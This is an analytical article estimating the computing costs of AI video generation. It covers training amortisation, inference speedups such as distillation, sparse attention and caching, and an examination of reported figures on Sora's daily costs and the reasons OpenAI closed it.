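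The price list also leaves out the cost of free clips. Omni has no free tier for developers, but Google lets people make videos for free in YouTube Shorts. Suppose a service makes four free clips for every one it sells, and each costs 20 cents to make. The buyer would have to pay a dollar for the service to break even, unless advertising or subscriptions covered the free ones. A company may be willing to run a free service at a loss if it keeps people on a social network or persuades some of them to subscribe.

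After the scandals over fake celebrities and sexualised images, sellers also have good reason to check prompts, uploaded photos and finished clips for abuse. Automated checks need far less computing than making the video, but difficult cases may need human reviewers, whose pay isn't included in estimates of GPU time.

Storage, by contrast, costs almost nothing. Coignion and colleagues put the average clip at about 2.5 megabytes and assume that companies keep three copies for one to three years, which takes 7.5 megabytes of disk space. They didn't calculate the cost in dollars, but storage accounts for less than 0.2% of each environmental impact they estimate.

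### How many clips pay for training?

Few companies publish what they spent on training a commercial video model, but ByteDance reported that Seaweed-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2025, took 665,000 H100-hours to train. Renting those hours would cost about $1.8 million at the October 2026 transaction price. Rents were different when ByteDance trained the model, so this figure is closer to the cost of repeating the work now.

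Coignion and colleagues treat Seaweed-7B as typical of video models published since 2024. Their energy figures range from 130 megawatt-hours for an efficient 14-billion-parameter model to 1,800 for a leading 30-billion-parameter one. At 700 watts per H100, that is about 186,000 to 2.6 million GPU-hours, or roughly $0.5 million to $7 million.

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model, because developers first test designs at a smaller scale and some of their runs fail. To estimate this extra cost for video models, Coignion and colleagues looked at two other kinds of AI model. Development added about half the cost of the final run for OLMo, a family of language models, but up to 40 times the cost of the final run for Moshi, a speech model with a new design. For video, they think development most likely adds three times the cost of the final run, bringing the total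 to four times that cost.

Every clip a company makes spreads this bill more thinly. Training falls to a tenth of the total computing cost when it equals one-ninth of what the company has spent on making clips:

clips needed = 9 × training cost ÷ chip cost per clip

The table uses the estimate for Seedance 1.5. By that estimate, an eight-second clip takes 525 seconds of H100 time, which costs about 40 cents at $2.74 an hour.

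| What the company trained | Training cost | Clips needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Efficient 14-billion-parameter model, final run only | $0.5 million | 11 million |
| Seaweed-7B, final run only | $1.8 million | 41 million |
| Seaweed-7B, with development | $7.3 million | 164 million |
| Leading 30-billion-parameter model, final run only | $7.0 million | 159 million |
| Leading 30-billion-parameter model, with development | $28 million | 635 million |

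A popular service can reach some of these totals quickly. Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, was making about 30 million clips a month at the end of 2025. At that rate it would take five and a half months to make 164 million clips and 21 months to make 635 million. Coignion and colleagues assume that a developer trains one or two new video models a year, so a developer with Kling's output might replace the most expensive model before training becomes a small share of its cost.

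The cheaper each clip is to make, the more clips a company needs for training to fall to the same share. If an eight-second clip cost 15 cents, as the Veo 3.1 estimate implies, the company would need about 2.6 times as many.

Training is still a large expense for the industry as a whole. Coignion and colleagues estimate that video services will make 7.16 billion clips in 2026, most of them short and low-resolution, and that making them and training the models will take 72,600 H100s. Renting that many for a year at $2.74 an hour each would cost $1.74 billion, or about 24 cents per clip. Their assumptions imply that roughly 9 or 10 cents of this goes to making the clip, 5 or 6 to idle chips and 9 to training.

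Training is such a large part of their estimate because they assume that 20 companies each train their own models, many of them for small audiences. Most of the clips they could count came from Grok Imagine. They estimate that it was making 3.8 billion a year in early 2026, after dividing by four to allow for the variations. A rival that spent as much on training as Seaweed-7B did, including development, but made only a hundredth as many clips as Grok Imagine would have to recover 19 cents per clip to cover that cost within a year.

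## How much cheaper can video generation get?

Researchers have made Wan's larger model more than 200 times as fast on one chip without lowering its score on a standard automatic quality test. Most of the speedup comes from making a clip in three or four passes through the transformer instead of a hundred. A company that already uses so few passes has much less left to gain.

### Fewer passes

Distillation trains a copy of a finished model to reach in a few denoising steps the result that the original reaches in many. The copy is called the student and the original is called the teacher. In progressive distillation, the student learns to match two of the teacher's steps with one of its own, then becomes the teacher for another round, which halves the number of steps again. *GPD* (Liang, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) used a related method to take Wan 2.1 from 48 steps to 6. It reports that the result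 was competitive with other methods on VBench, which automatically scores clips on 16 qualities, including smoothness of motion and match to the prompt.

The student can also learn to produce the guided result directly. It then needs one pass per step instead of the teacher's two, so four steps take four passes.

Many developers now use distribution matching to get down to three or four steps. The student makes a clip, and the training software adds noise to it. The teacher and a second network, which has learned only from the student's clips, each predict how to remove that noise. The difference between their predictions shows how the student's clips differ from what the teacher would make, and training adjusts the student to reduce that difference.

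This method penalises the student for making clips that the teacher would rarely make, but hardly penalises it for leaving out clips that the teacher would make often. The student can therefore settle into a narrow range of safe results. *Parallel Decoding Distillation for Fast Image and Video Generation* (2026) says that fast video models commonly lose variety and movement in this way, and proposes a method that keeps more variety with four to eight passes. *Generative World Renderer at the Speed of Play* (2026), which cut 50 steps to 4, reports a loss of fine detail too. The loss of variety may be more obvious to a user who asks for four versions of a scene than in a test that scores each clip by itself.

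### Fewer comparisons

Attention accounts for more than two-thirds of the operations in Wan's standard clip, but most of its comparisons have very little effect on the result. Sparse attention is meant to skip those comparisons, but it is difficult to identify them without making them all first.

*JetDiffusion* (Wu, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups neighbouring tokens into small cubes. A 720p clip in the paper has 76,800 tokens, grouped into 300 cubes. The software averages the tokens in each cube and compares the averages, which takes 90,000 comparisons, while full attention would take 5.9 billion. For each cube, it then finds the 30 best matches and compares individual tokens only with those in the matching cubes, which skips 90% of the token comparisons. It also mixes in a rough summary of all 300 cubes, so that distant parts of the clip still have some influence.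 Other methods use simpler patterns. *Sparse Attention for Visual Generation* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Sparse VideoGen, which chooses for each part of the attention whether to compare tokens within a frame or across frames.

Skipping 90% of the comparisons doesn't make attention ten times as fast. GPUs process comparisons in rectangular blocks, and a block with one useful comparison takes as long as a full one. In an example from Zhang, Guo and colleagues, a chip that needs 16 comparisons computes only those if they line up with the blocks, but 56 if they are scattered. In Wu and colleagues' tests, skipping 90% of the comparisons made attention 5.7 times as fast on a GB300, one of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips, and 6.2 times as fast on an RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming PCs.

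The rest of the model still takes as long as before. The overall gain follows a simple formula:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a/r + w)

Here a is attention's share of the original time, r is how many times faster attention becomes, and w is the extra time spent choosing what to skip, as a share of the original time. For Wan's standard clip, a is about 0.69 if time is proportional to the number of operations. If r is 6 and w is 0, the computing needed for the clip falls by a factor of 2.3. Even if attention took no time, it would fall by a factor of only 3.2.

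Published tests fit this pattern. *SPADE* (2026) made attention 2.3 to 3.4 times as fast on several Wan and HunyuanVideo models, but the whole process only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. *ESTRA* (2026), which needs no retraining, skips up to 99% of comparisons and made the larger Wan model 3.55 times as fast on Nvidia's H20 chip. Skipping 95% of comparisons already made it 3.26 times as fast.

Quality falls faster as the software skips more blocks. *LoSA* (2026) found that dropping about 40% of the blocks lost only 1% of the total weight that attention gives to tokens, but that each further cut lost disproportionately more. Methods that skip 90% or more of the blocks usually compensate by retraining the model or estimating what they left out.

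### Smaller numbers and fewer tokens

Wan normally stores each parameter in 16 bits. With 8 or 4 bits, the chip moves less data and can do more operations per second, but this introduces rounding errors. Only Nvidia's newer chips, such as the B200 and GB300, handle the 4-bit format NVFP4 directly, so H100s can't get the full benefit. In Wu and colleagues' tests of the larger Wan model, lower precision alone made attention 3.7 times as fast on the RTX 5090 and 1.7 times as fast on the GB300.

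Rounding a model's numbers visibly damages its video if developers do it only after training. *LongLive-2.0* (2026), a model for long videos, produced blurred eyes when its developers converted it to 4 bits after training. When they trained it in 4 bits, the eyes stayed sharp.

Stronger compression reduces the number of tokens. For a five-second clip at 24 frames per second, *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) compares an autoencoder that produces 76,000 tokens with one that produces 19,000. In a model of Wan's dimensions, using the smaller number would cut the computing for attention to a sixteenth and the total to about an eighth. The heavily compressed clips looked slightly blurrier, because the decoder has to rebuild each patch from less information. Changing the autoencoder also means retraining the transformer that works on its output.

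### Reusing results between steps

Consecutive denoising steps often produce similar intermediate results. Caching stores and reuses some of them, so the software can skip all or part of a pass. TeaCache, for example, estimates how much the output has changed since the last full calculation and runs the transformer again when the estimate passes a threshold.

Raising the caching threshold reduces computation but makes the video differ more from the uncached version. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces tests by Haghighi and Alahi on Wan 2.1 at 480p, with a 50-step schedule. TeaCache ran the model 33 times at a lower threshold and 25 times at a higher one, but the higher threshold produced about 3.6 times the squared pixel error relative to uncached clips. SenCache, a newer method that also requires no retraining, ran the model 21 times, 58% fewer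 than the full 50, and had a smaller error than TeaCache at 25 runs.

These tests measure how closely a clip matches the one the full model would have made, so a clip can score badly and still look fine. Visible failures tend to occur in difficult scenes. *WorldCache* (Nawaz et al., 2026) notes that stored results go stale when there is a lot of movement or fine texture.

Caches can also take up a lot of memory. *LRQ-Cache* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that caches that predict the next result from earlier ones used 109 to 346 gibibytes per video, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100. The paper's compression method reduced this to 2.3 to 4.9 gibibytes.

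### Making video a few frames at a time

Wan generates all the frames of a clip together, so the viewer sees nothing until the last pass is over. An autoregressive video model generates one frame or short chunk at a time and shows each before starting the next. Each chunk draws only on earlier ones, which the model keeps in a key-value cache, as a chatbot does with the text so far. If the model uses only a fixed window of earlier chunks, each extra second of video takes the same amount of computing. A ten-second clip then takes twice as much computing as a five-second one, compared with 3.2 times as much in Wan.

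The weakness is that mistakes build up, because a model trained on real footage has to continue from its own imperfect frames when someone uses it, as *Causal-rCM* (2026) explains. Self Forcing, a training method from 2025, makes the model continue from its own frames during training too. Mao and colleagues reproduce its results on one H100 at 480p. The smaller Wan model made 0.78 frames per second and showed its first frame after 103 seconds. The Self Forcing version made 17 frames per second and showed its first after 0.69 seconds, with almost the same VBench score (84.31 against 84.26). Much of the 22-fold gain in frame rate comes from distillation, which is part of the same training.

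Once the denoising passes take little time, other parts of the software start to matter. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, timed an earlier streaming model that needed 272 milliseconds on a B200 for each group of four frames. Denoising took only 30% of that time, and the decoder, which had hardly mattered when a clip took half an hour, took more than half. *FastFrames* replaced the decoder with a simpler one that takes about a millisecond, replaced the cache-update pass with a small network, and tuned the rest. This cut the total to 36 milliseconds, with a slightly higher VBench score.

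At that rate, generating five seconds of 480p video takes about 0.8 seconds on a B200, which costs a fifth of a cent at late November's rental price. That is for a small model at low resolution. The 14-billion-parameter version takes 158 milliseconds per group on one chip. Eight chips bring that down to 45 milliseconds, fast enough to feel immediate, but use 2.3 times as much chip time.

### Which savings multiply

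Savings from different techniques multiply when each technique removes different work. *USV* (2025) points out that distillation reduces the number of passes but leaves the attention within each pass largely unchanged. Sparse attention can then reduce the computation in each remaining pass.

Sparse attention and lower precision also combine well. On the GB300, Wu and colleagues measured separate speedups of 5.7 and 1.7 times, which would multiply to about 10, but using both made attention 8 times as fast. On the RTX 5090, using both made it 29.9 times as fast, more than the roughly 23 times that multiplying the separate speedups would give, perhaps because the combined version also had better-tuned software.

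The savings from caching and distillation overlap much more. Caching works because neighbouring steps are alike, but a distilled model takes a few large steps that have less in common. If caching alone cuts 100 passes to 50 and distillation alone cuts them to four, using both probably won't cut them to two.

Compression reduces the benefit of sparse attention in the same way. In a model of Wan's size, attention is 69% of the computation at 76,000 tokens but only 36% at 19,000. Removing all attention at 19,000 tokens would make the model at most 1.6 times as fast.

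The errors can also combine. For instance, rounding may change which comparisons a sparse method keeps. When Wu and colleagues distilled the smaller Wan model to three steps, it scored 82.7 on VBench at full precision with full attention. Adding 4-bit arithmetic and 90% sparsity in the same training run lowered the score to 81.7. They recovered the lost point by training in stages, with the model adapting to 4-bit arithmetic first.

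### One clip, recomputed

Wan's standard clip took 1,875 seconds on an H100. We can estimate what two of these methods would save by assuming that a distilled version needs four passes and that sparse attention runs six times as fast as full attention. Wu and colleagues measured about that speedup at 90% sparsity on other chips.

Four passes with full attention take 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, one twenty-fifth of the original number. Sparse attention then cuts the time for each pass to 43% of that. Decoding takes as long as before. Chou and colleagues' timing of Wan's decoder implies about 7 seconds for this clip on a B200, so the table uses 10 seconds for the slower H100. Rent is still $2.74 an hour.

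| Version | Denoising | Decoding | Total | Rent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 passes, full attention | 1,865 s | 10 s | 1,875 s | $1.43 |
| 4 passes, full attention | 75 s | 10 s | 85 s | $0.064 |
| 4 passes, sparse attention | 32 s | 10 s | 42 s | $0.032 |

Distillation and sparse attention together make the clip 45 times cheaper, with distillation contributing a factor of 22 and sparse attention a factor of 2. Decoding's share of the time rises from 0.5% to almost a quarter, so a faster decoder would now save a larger share of the time than it would have at the start.

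Real systems have gone further by also using lower-precision arithmetic. *TurboDiffusion* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) cut the same model's time on an RTX 5090 from 4,767 seconds to 24, excluding text encoding and decoding. It used three steps, 90% sparsity and 8-bit arithmetic. The paper recommends four steps for consistently good quality, which would take somewhat longer.

### Faster than what?

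TurboDiffusion is 199 times as fast as the original software for Wan, but only three times as fast as FastVideo, another optimised system, which took 72.6 seconds on the same card. Wu and colleagues' newer system, JetDiffusion, is 273 times as fast as the original model on an RTX 5090, but only 1.6 times as fast at denoising as LightWan2.2, a competing system from a few months earlier. A company already running something like LightWan2.2 would cut its bill for denoising by about 37% by switching to JetDiffusion.

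The gain also depends on the chip. JetDiffusion's gain on the GB300 was 119 times, less than half its gain on the RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 had more room to improve because full attention had been almost seven times as slow on it, and it was also running older attention software. After the improvements, the two chips' attention speeds differed by less than a factor of two.

Sora and Veo may already use many of these methods, so the earlier estimate for Veo 3.1, 6 to 8 cents for five seconds of video, shouldn't be divided by 45. That estimate is already about a twentieth of the cost of running Wan on public software, and much of the gap may come from the same methods.

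Quality comparisons have a similar problem. JetDiffusion's version of the larger Wan model scores 84.1 on VBench, above the original's 81.8, but 4-bit arithmetic and three steps are unlikely to have improved the video. Wu and colleagues gave both models VBench's short prompts, which probably held the original back because Wan was trained on long captions. The smaller Wan model scores 79.7 in their tests, 83.8 in Chou and colleagues' and 84.3 in the results that Mao and colleagues reproduce, so differences in test settings can outweigh differences between methods. Wu and colleagues also timed their system with a small, fast decoder but used Wan's own decoder for the main quality scores.

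### Drafts before final versions

A company can also save computing by offering low-resolution drafts. Google sells 360p clips from Omni for about a third of the 720p price, so a user can make several and upscale only the one they choose. In a model like Wan, a 360p clip takes about an eighth as much computing as a 720p one, so four drafts would take about half as much as one 720p clip.

The advertising agency that needed four attempts at a ten-second shot would pay about 92 cents for four drafts instead of $2.80. Even if upscaling the chosen draft cost as much as making a new 720p clip, the agency would pay about $1.62 in total.

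Researchers use a similar approach within a single system. *Ultra Flash* (2026) makes a 480p draft video with the smaller Wan model, then enlarges it while it is still in compressed form. The upscaler has to generate detail that the draft lacks, so small text and distant faces are likely weak points. It also can't do much to fix physical errors in the draft, such as a person walking through a table.

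### Why the total bill can still rise

Cheaper clips encourage people to ask for more, which economists call the rebound effect. The distilled Wan clip costs 3.2 cents. Making it ten seconds long at 1080p and 24 frames per second would multiply the number of tokens by 6.6 and raise the cost to about 45 cents, assuming the same four passes and the same gain from sparse attention. Four attempts would cost $1.80, more than a single five-second clip from the original model.

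Sound adds less, and distillation could absorb the extra prediction that LTX-2 uses for guidance, in the same way as it absorbs ordinary guidance.

The number of clips can grow without any such limit. At Kling's rate of 30 million clips a month, the chips would cost $43 million a month at $1.43 a clip, but less than $1 million at 3.2 cents. Few companies would have offered that many clips at the higher cost, so the difference isn't really a saving. Buyers may not save either, since a customer who orders 43% more video after Google's 30% price cut spends as much as before.

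Streaming could increase use in another way, because a game or simulation made of generated video needs new frames for as long as someone is playing. The fast version of Apple's larger model runs on eight B200s. At late November's rental prices, an hour of play would cost about $76 if one player had all eight chips. The chips would be idle between responses, so a provider could share them among several players, but each player might then have to wait for the others' frames.

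## What did Sora cost OpenAI to run?

OpenAI never published Sora's running costs. Forbes estimated in November 2025 that Sora could be costing as much as $15 million a day, and The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that it was losing about $1 million a day. Forbes's estimate is probably too high, because it is based on many more clips than OpenAI's own staff counted. Sora more likely cost a few million dollars a day in the autumn of 2025, and that could well have fallen to about $1 million by the time OpenAI decided to close it.

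### How Forbes arrived at $15 million

Forbes (2025) multiplied an estimated cost per clip by an estimated number of clips. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, estimated the cost at about $1.30 for a 10-second clip. He assumed that each clip took about 40 minutes of GPU time in total, for instance ten minutes on four GPUs, and that renting a GPU cost just under $2 an hour.

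For the number of clips, Forbes started with 4.5 million app users. A.J. Kourabi of SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, suggested that a quarter of them posted an average of ten videos a day:

4.5 million users × 25% × 10 clips × $1.30 ≈ $14.6 million a day

At that rate, Sora would have cost more than $5 billion a year. Forbes said the estimate was rough and that OpenAI had declined to share usage data or comment on it. Later articles often left out these caveats. *Why Sora failed* (Asplund, 2026), an analysis from the research firm Sacra, still gave $15 million a day as a fact in April 2026, after the Journal had reported a figure one-fifteenth as large.

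Forbes also quoted Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, who wrote on 30 October 2025 that "the economics are currently completely unsustainable". This is strong evidence that OpenAI was losing money on Sora, because Peebles was in charge of the product and his comment reflected badly on it. But he gave no amount, and his comment would also fit a loss of $2 million a day.

### Did a clip really cost $1.30?

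Forty minutes of GPU time is possible but looks high for a commercial model. The larger Wan model, running on public software, would need about 100 minutes on an H100 to generate ten seconds of 720p video. The outside estimates imply about 13 minutes for Seedance 1.5 and about 5 for Veo 3.1.

Sora's speed also points to a lower figure. Artificial Analysis timed Sora 2 Pro at 448 seconds per video. If four GPUs worked on a video throughout, the video took 30 minutes of GPU time, or 97 cents at Mathivanan's rent. Most people used the ordinary Sora 2, which OpenAI sold to developers at a third of Pro's price and which probably needed less computing. But OpenAI may have used more than four GPUs per clip, and it may have made the software faster between Mathivanan's estimate and the test.

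Forbes checked the $1.30 estimate against OpenAI's API prices, which were $1 for a 10-second clip from Sora 2 and $3 for one from Sora 2 Pro. (DeepLearning.AI's comparison lists Pro at about $5, which may be for a higher resolution.) Forbes reasoned that the estimate was about right if OpenAI wasn't yet adding a profit margin, but relying on that assumption makes the check weak.

The price of extra clips in the app is more informative. Engadget's *OpenAI now sells extra Sora credits for $4* reported that OpenAI began selling them in packs of ten at the end of October, which works out to 40 cents a clip before Apple's commission. If each clip cost $1.30 to make, OpenAI lost at least 90 cents on each sale. Peebles said at the time that the company wouldn't have enough GPUs to keep the free allowance as the app grew. Selling GPU time for less than a third of its cost would be an odd response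 to a shortage, though OpenAI may have wanted to find out whether people would pay at all.

The $1.30 leaves out some costs. If OpenAI kept enough chips for Sora's busiest hours and left the spare ones idle at other times, the demand pattern that Coignion and colleagues found would raise the cost to about $2.10. Chip rents have also risen since then, and at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, 40 minutes of chip time would cost $1.83.

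Parallax's *OpenAI Spent $15 Million a Day*, a blog post narrated by an AI model, gives a much larger figure of $130 a clip. That is almost certainly $1.30 with the decimal point misplaced, since at $130 each, the clips in Forbes's estimate would have cost nearly $1.5 billion a day.

### How many clips did people make?

Rohan Sahai, Sora's product lead, said in Sequoia Capital's November 2025 podcast *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that he thought users were making almost seven million clips a day. Forbes had assumed 11.3 million. The gap is wider than it looks, because Forbes counted only posted clips, while Sahai's figure seems to cover all clips, including unposted drafts.

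Sahai may have been describing a slightly earlier period. In the same conversation, Peebles called the app "totally free" and spoke of charging for extra use in the future, so they probably recorded it before the end of October. OpenAI released the Android app on 4 November, six days before Forbes published its estimate, and output may have grown between the recording and the estimate.

Even so, 4.5 million is too many users for this calculation. Forbes, citing the app-tracking firm Appfigures, reported four million downloads by Halloween, but later Appfigures data put the total at about three million. The table combines the monthly figures in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* with a February figure from iAfrica.

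| Month | Downloads, iPhone and Android (millions) | Total so far (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| September 2025 (launch day only) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| October 2025 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| November 2025 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| December 2025 | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| January 2026 | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| February 2026 | 1.1 | 10.7 |

These are estimates too, and they have changed over time. In *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*, Broderick and Bumas also used Appfigures data but gave 3.2 million downloads for December, a million more than Neowin. By their count, iPhone downloads were falling while Android downloads were still rising, so the total hardly changed that month.

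Sora's user count peaked at about a million soon after launch, then fell below 500,000 over the following months. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), the Wall Street Journal's report on the closure, cites these figures from the web-analytics firm Similarweb. The report doesn't specify whether they are daily or monthly users, but Kotaku and DeepLearning.AI both describe them as daily.

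That reading fits the other evidence. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) reports that Sora had 4.7 million monthly users in March, according to Sensor Tower, another tracking firm. Just under 500,000 people opened the app on a typical day, so the average monthly user would have opened it about three days a month.

Forbes's assumptions imply that 1.1 million people posted videos every day, more than Sora's total daily users at its peak. The share of users who posted is also uncertain. According to a person who heard him, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in October 2025 that 20% to 30% of Sora users made videos and that most of those people shared them only in private. The Information, which reported the remarks, calculated that at most 10% to 15% of users posted publicly. Sahai gave higher figures, saying that people made something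 on about 70% of their return visits and that 30% of people posted. Altman's figures may be lower because he was counting everyone who had joined, including those who rarely came back.

The bill depended on how many clips people made, whether or not they posted them, because scrolling through finished videos uses almost no GPU time. Seven million clips from a million daily users is an average of seven each, or ten for each person who made any, if 70% did. Both averages are well within the daily limits. Storyboard18's *Sora no longer fully free as OpenAI introduces paid credits* reported that most users could make 30 clips a day and ChatGPT Pro subscribers 100 before they had to buy more.

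At $1.30 each, seven million clips a day would have cost $9.1 million and kept about 194,000 GPUs busy around the clock. Coignion and colleagues estimate that the entire video industry needs 72,600 H100s in 2026, including for training. Their estimate could be too low, but the gap is another reason to suspect that a Sora clip took less than 40 minutes of GPU time.

### What does "losing a million dollars a day" mean?

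The Journal's figure comes from one unnamed person "familiar with the matter". Jin and Toonkel don't say which month it refers to or which expenses it includes.

They wrote that Sora was "losing" the money, so the figure should be Sora's costs minus its income. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* and 80 Level's *Sora Was Reportedly Costing OpenAI $1 Million Per Day* soon described it as what Sora cost, while No Film School's *OpenAI’s Sora Was Reportedly Losing Around $1 Million Per Day* still called it a loss.

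Sora's cost was probably not far above its loss. For its costs to have been $2 million a day, OpenAI would have had to credit it with about $30 million a month in income, the full price of 1.5 million ChatGPT Plus subscriptions or 150,000 Pro subscriptions. An app with fewer than 500,000 daily users, many of whom paid nothing, is unlikely to have earned that much.

The figure may include more than the chips that made clips, such as moderators, engineers and the chips the Sora team used for research. Training may be a small part of it. If Sora 2 cost $28 million to develop, as the earlier estimate for a leading model suggests, that adds about $160,000 a day over the 176 days from the app's launch to the closure announcement. But Sora 2 may have cost much more to develop, which would mean that less of the million went on making clips.

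### Can both figures be right?

The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because they describe different periods. Forbes estimated Sora's costs in early November 2025, the month downloads peaked. The Journal's source was probably describing a later, quieter period, since the Journal gives the figure right after describing falling use. Zilliz, a database company, gets the order backwards on its website when it says costs rose from $1 million to $15 million a day as Sora grew.

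The table shows what the chips would have cost each day at different levels of use. One column uses Mathivanan's 40 minutes per clip, and the others use the estimates for Seedance 1.5 and Veo 3.1. All the columns use a price of just under $2 per GPU-hour.

| Clips per day | $1.30 a clip (40 minutes) | $0.43 a clip (13 minutes) | $0.17 a clip (5 minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 11.3 million (Forbes) | $14.6 million | $4.9 million | $1.9 million |
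| 7 million (Sahai) | $9.1 million | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |
| 3.5 million (half as many users, same habits) | $4.6 million | $1.5 million | $0.6 million |
| 770,000 | $1.0 million | $0.3 million | $0.1 million |

If Sora's costs fell from $15 million a day to $1 million, the drop in users explains only a small part of the decline. Halving the number of users would cut the daily cost to $7.5 million, and the cost per user would still have to fall more than sevenfold to reach $1 million.

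The drop is easier to explain if we start from Sahai's seven million clips. At $1.30 each, $1 million a day pays for about 770,000 clips, or roughly one and a half for each of 500,000 users. In the autumn, the average was about seven. People probably made fewer clips as the novelty wore off, and OpenAI had warned that it would cut the free allowance, which had gone from 30 clips a day to about five by the time of the closure, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

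OpenAI probably also found cheaper ways to make each clip. Peebles said on the podcast that the research team was making good progress on affordability, and methods such as distillation can cut costs many times over. If 500,000 users each made three clips a day at 67 cents a clip, the total would be about $1 million a day. OpenAI hasn't published the number of clips per user or the cost per clip, but neither figure would be surprising.

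A cost of $1 million a day is believable for early 2026. For the autumn, $9 million a day is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because it combines OpenAI's clip count with a cost per clip that looks high. If Sora used about as much GPU time as Seedance is estimated to use, the chips would have cost about $3 million a day.

### What did Sora earn?

In-app purchases brought in about $2.1 million over the app's life, according to Appfigures data that iAfrica reported. That averages roughly $12,000 a day up to the closure announcement, or a little over 1% of the reported loss. If people spent it all on the $4 packs, they bought about 5.3 million clips, fewer than users made in a single day the previous autumn.

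Users' spending fell along with downloads. Neowin put it at $540,000 for December, and a 32% drop in January would leave about $367,000. By then the total was $1.4 million. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) repeated that older total in late March as all that Sora "only ever made", and compared it with a cost of $15 million a day. This sets the highest estimate of Sora's costs against one small part of its income.

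The largest part of Sora's income probably came from ChatGPT subscriptions, as DeepLearning.AI reports, but those also paid for everything else in ChatGPT. The fairest measure of Sora's contribution is the subscription income OpenAI would have lost without it, and the company hasn't published the data outsiders would need to calculate this.

OpenAI hasn't published its API sales either. Sahai said the API was for specialised uses that OpenAI didn't want to build its own products for, and his colleagues mentioned the toymaker Mattel as a customer. If developers had bought 100,000 ten-second clips a day from the ordinary model, they would have paid $100,000 a day. At a computing cost of 43 cents a clip, OpenAI would have kept $57,000 of that, and at $1.30 a clip it would have lost $30,000.

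Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal to let Sora users make videos with Disney characters. The investment wouldn't have counted as income from Sora, and Jin and Toonkel report that it never went through.

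## Why did OpenAI close Sora?

OpenAI closed Sora mainly because it was short of chips and expected to earn more by using them for coding and business products. Sora was also losing money and users, which made it easier to give up, but the financial losses were small for a company of OpenAI's size. Copyright disputes, worries about the brand and an expected share sale probably contributed, though there is little evidence that any of them alone would have ended Sora.

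### How the decision came about

Jin and Toonkel's account in The Wall Street Journal is the fullest, though it relies partly on unnamed sources. By the end of 2025, use of Sora had stopped growing, and executives who were tightening spending before the share sale began to look at Sora more critically. The Sora team was about to train a new model that would generate video inside ChatGPT. OpenAI worked out what the training would cost and cancelled it. For a time the company still planned to sell video through ChatGPT, but it later dropped that plan too.

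An internal dashboard showed researchers at OpenAI how many chips each group had. Some were surprised by how many Sora had, because video earned little and did nothing to improve the company's language models. Inc.'s *OpenAI Just Killed Sora and It's All Anthropic's Fault* quotes reporting by The Information that employees complained Sora was "a drag on the company's computing resources".

Meanwhile, OpenAI was falling behind Anthropic, whose coding tool, Claude Code, had become popular with software engineers. OpenAI had its own coding tool, Codex, and was weeks from finishing a new language model code-named Spud. Jin and Toonkel report that OpenAI needed more chips to run the coding and business products that would use Spud. So at least part of the shortage was in chips for serving customers, and it would continue after Spud was trained.

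Competition was hurting OpenAI's sales. A month after the company announced the closure, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets that year as Anthropic gained coding and business customers.

### What OpenAI's leaders said

The week before OpenAI announced Sora's closure, Fidji Simo, who ran its applications, told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to a CNBC report cited in Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. The day it announced the closure, OpenAI also said it would stop trying to handle purchases inside its shopping service, so closing Sora was part of a wider retreat from consumer products.

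OpenAI's public statement mentioned focus and growing demand for computing. A spokeswoman told Jin and Toonkel that the company was giving its computing to whatever produced the most long-term economic value.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he loved Sora but that the company had to "concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on "automated researchers and companies", according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. In his first interview after the closure, he said he expected automated AI researchers to fit a decade of scientific discovery into a year, and people working alone to build billion-dollar companies with AI agents, according to the summary of Mostly Human's *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman*.

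OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the most detailed explanation in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said OpenAI didn't have enough computing power even for his two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that could solve hard problems. He also called Sora "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT language models. An improvement to GPT could help with chat, coding and speech at once, while Sora needed its own line of research. He said OpenAI kept image generation because its image generator is built on GPT.

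Brockman's comparison with images doesn't settle whether Sora's design mattered more than the computing it needed. People used image generation a lot in ChatGPT, and a picture usually needs far less computing than a video, so OpenAI might have kept image generation whatever its design.

In August, Altman spoke about Sora again on David Senra's podcast. He called it a good product that could have become a good business, but said it used too much computing when Codex had priority, according to 雷峰网's article *Sora 为什么输给 Codex？* ("Why did Sora lose to Codex?").

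These explanations are consistent with one another, but they also make OpenAI look good, because having a better use for the chips is a more flattering reason to close an app than users losing interest. The complaints from staff are useful evidence because they point to the same shortage and didn't help the company's image.

### Losses, chips and users

Accounts of the closure often conflate three claims: Sora lost money, its chips were worth more elsewhere, and few people kept using it. Boing Boing says OpenAI closed Sora because it realised the product would never be profitable. Drawing on the Journal's reporting, Tangermann argues in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* that OpenAI did it because it wanted the chips, not because of the bills. Altman's August remark fits Tangermann's version better, since a company can close a potentially profitable product if another would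 make more money.

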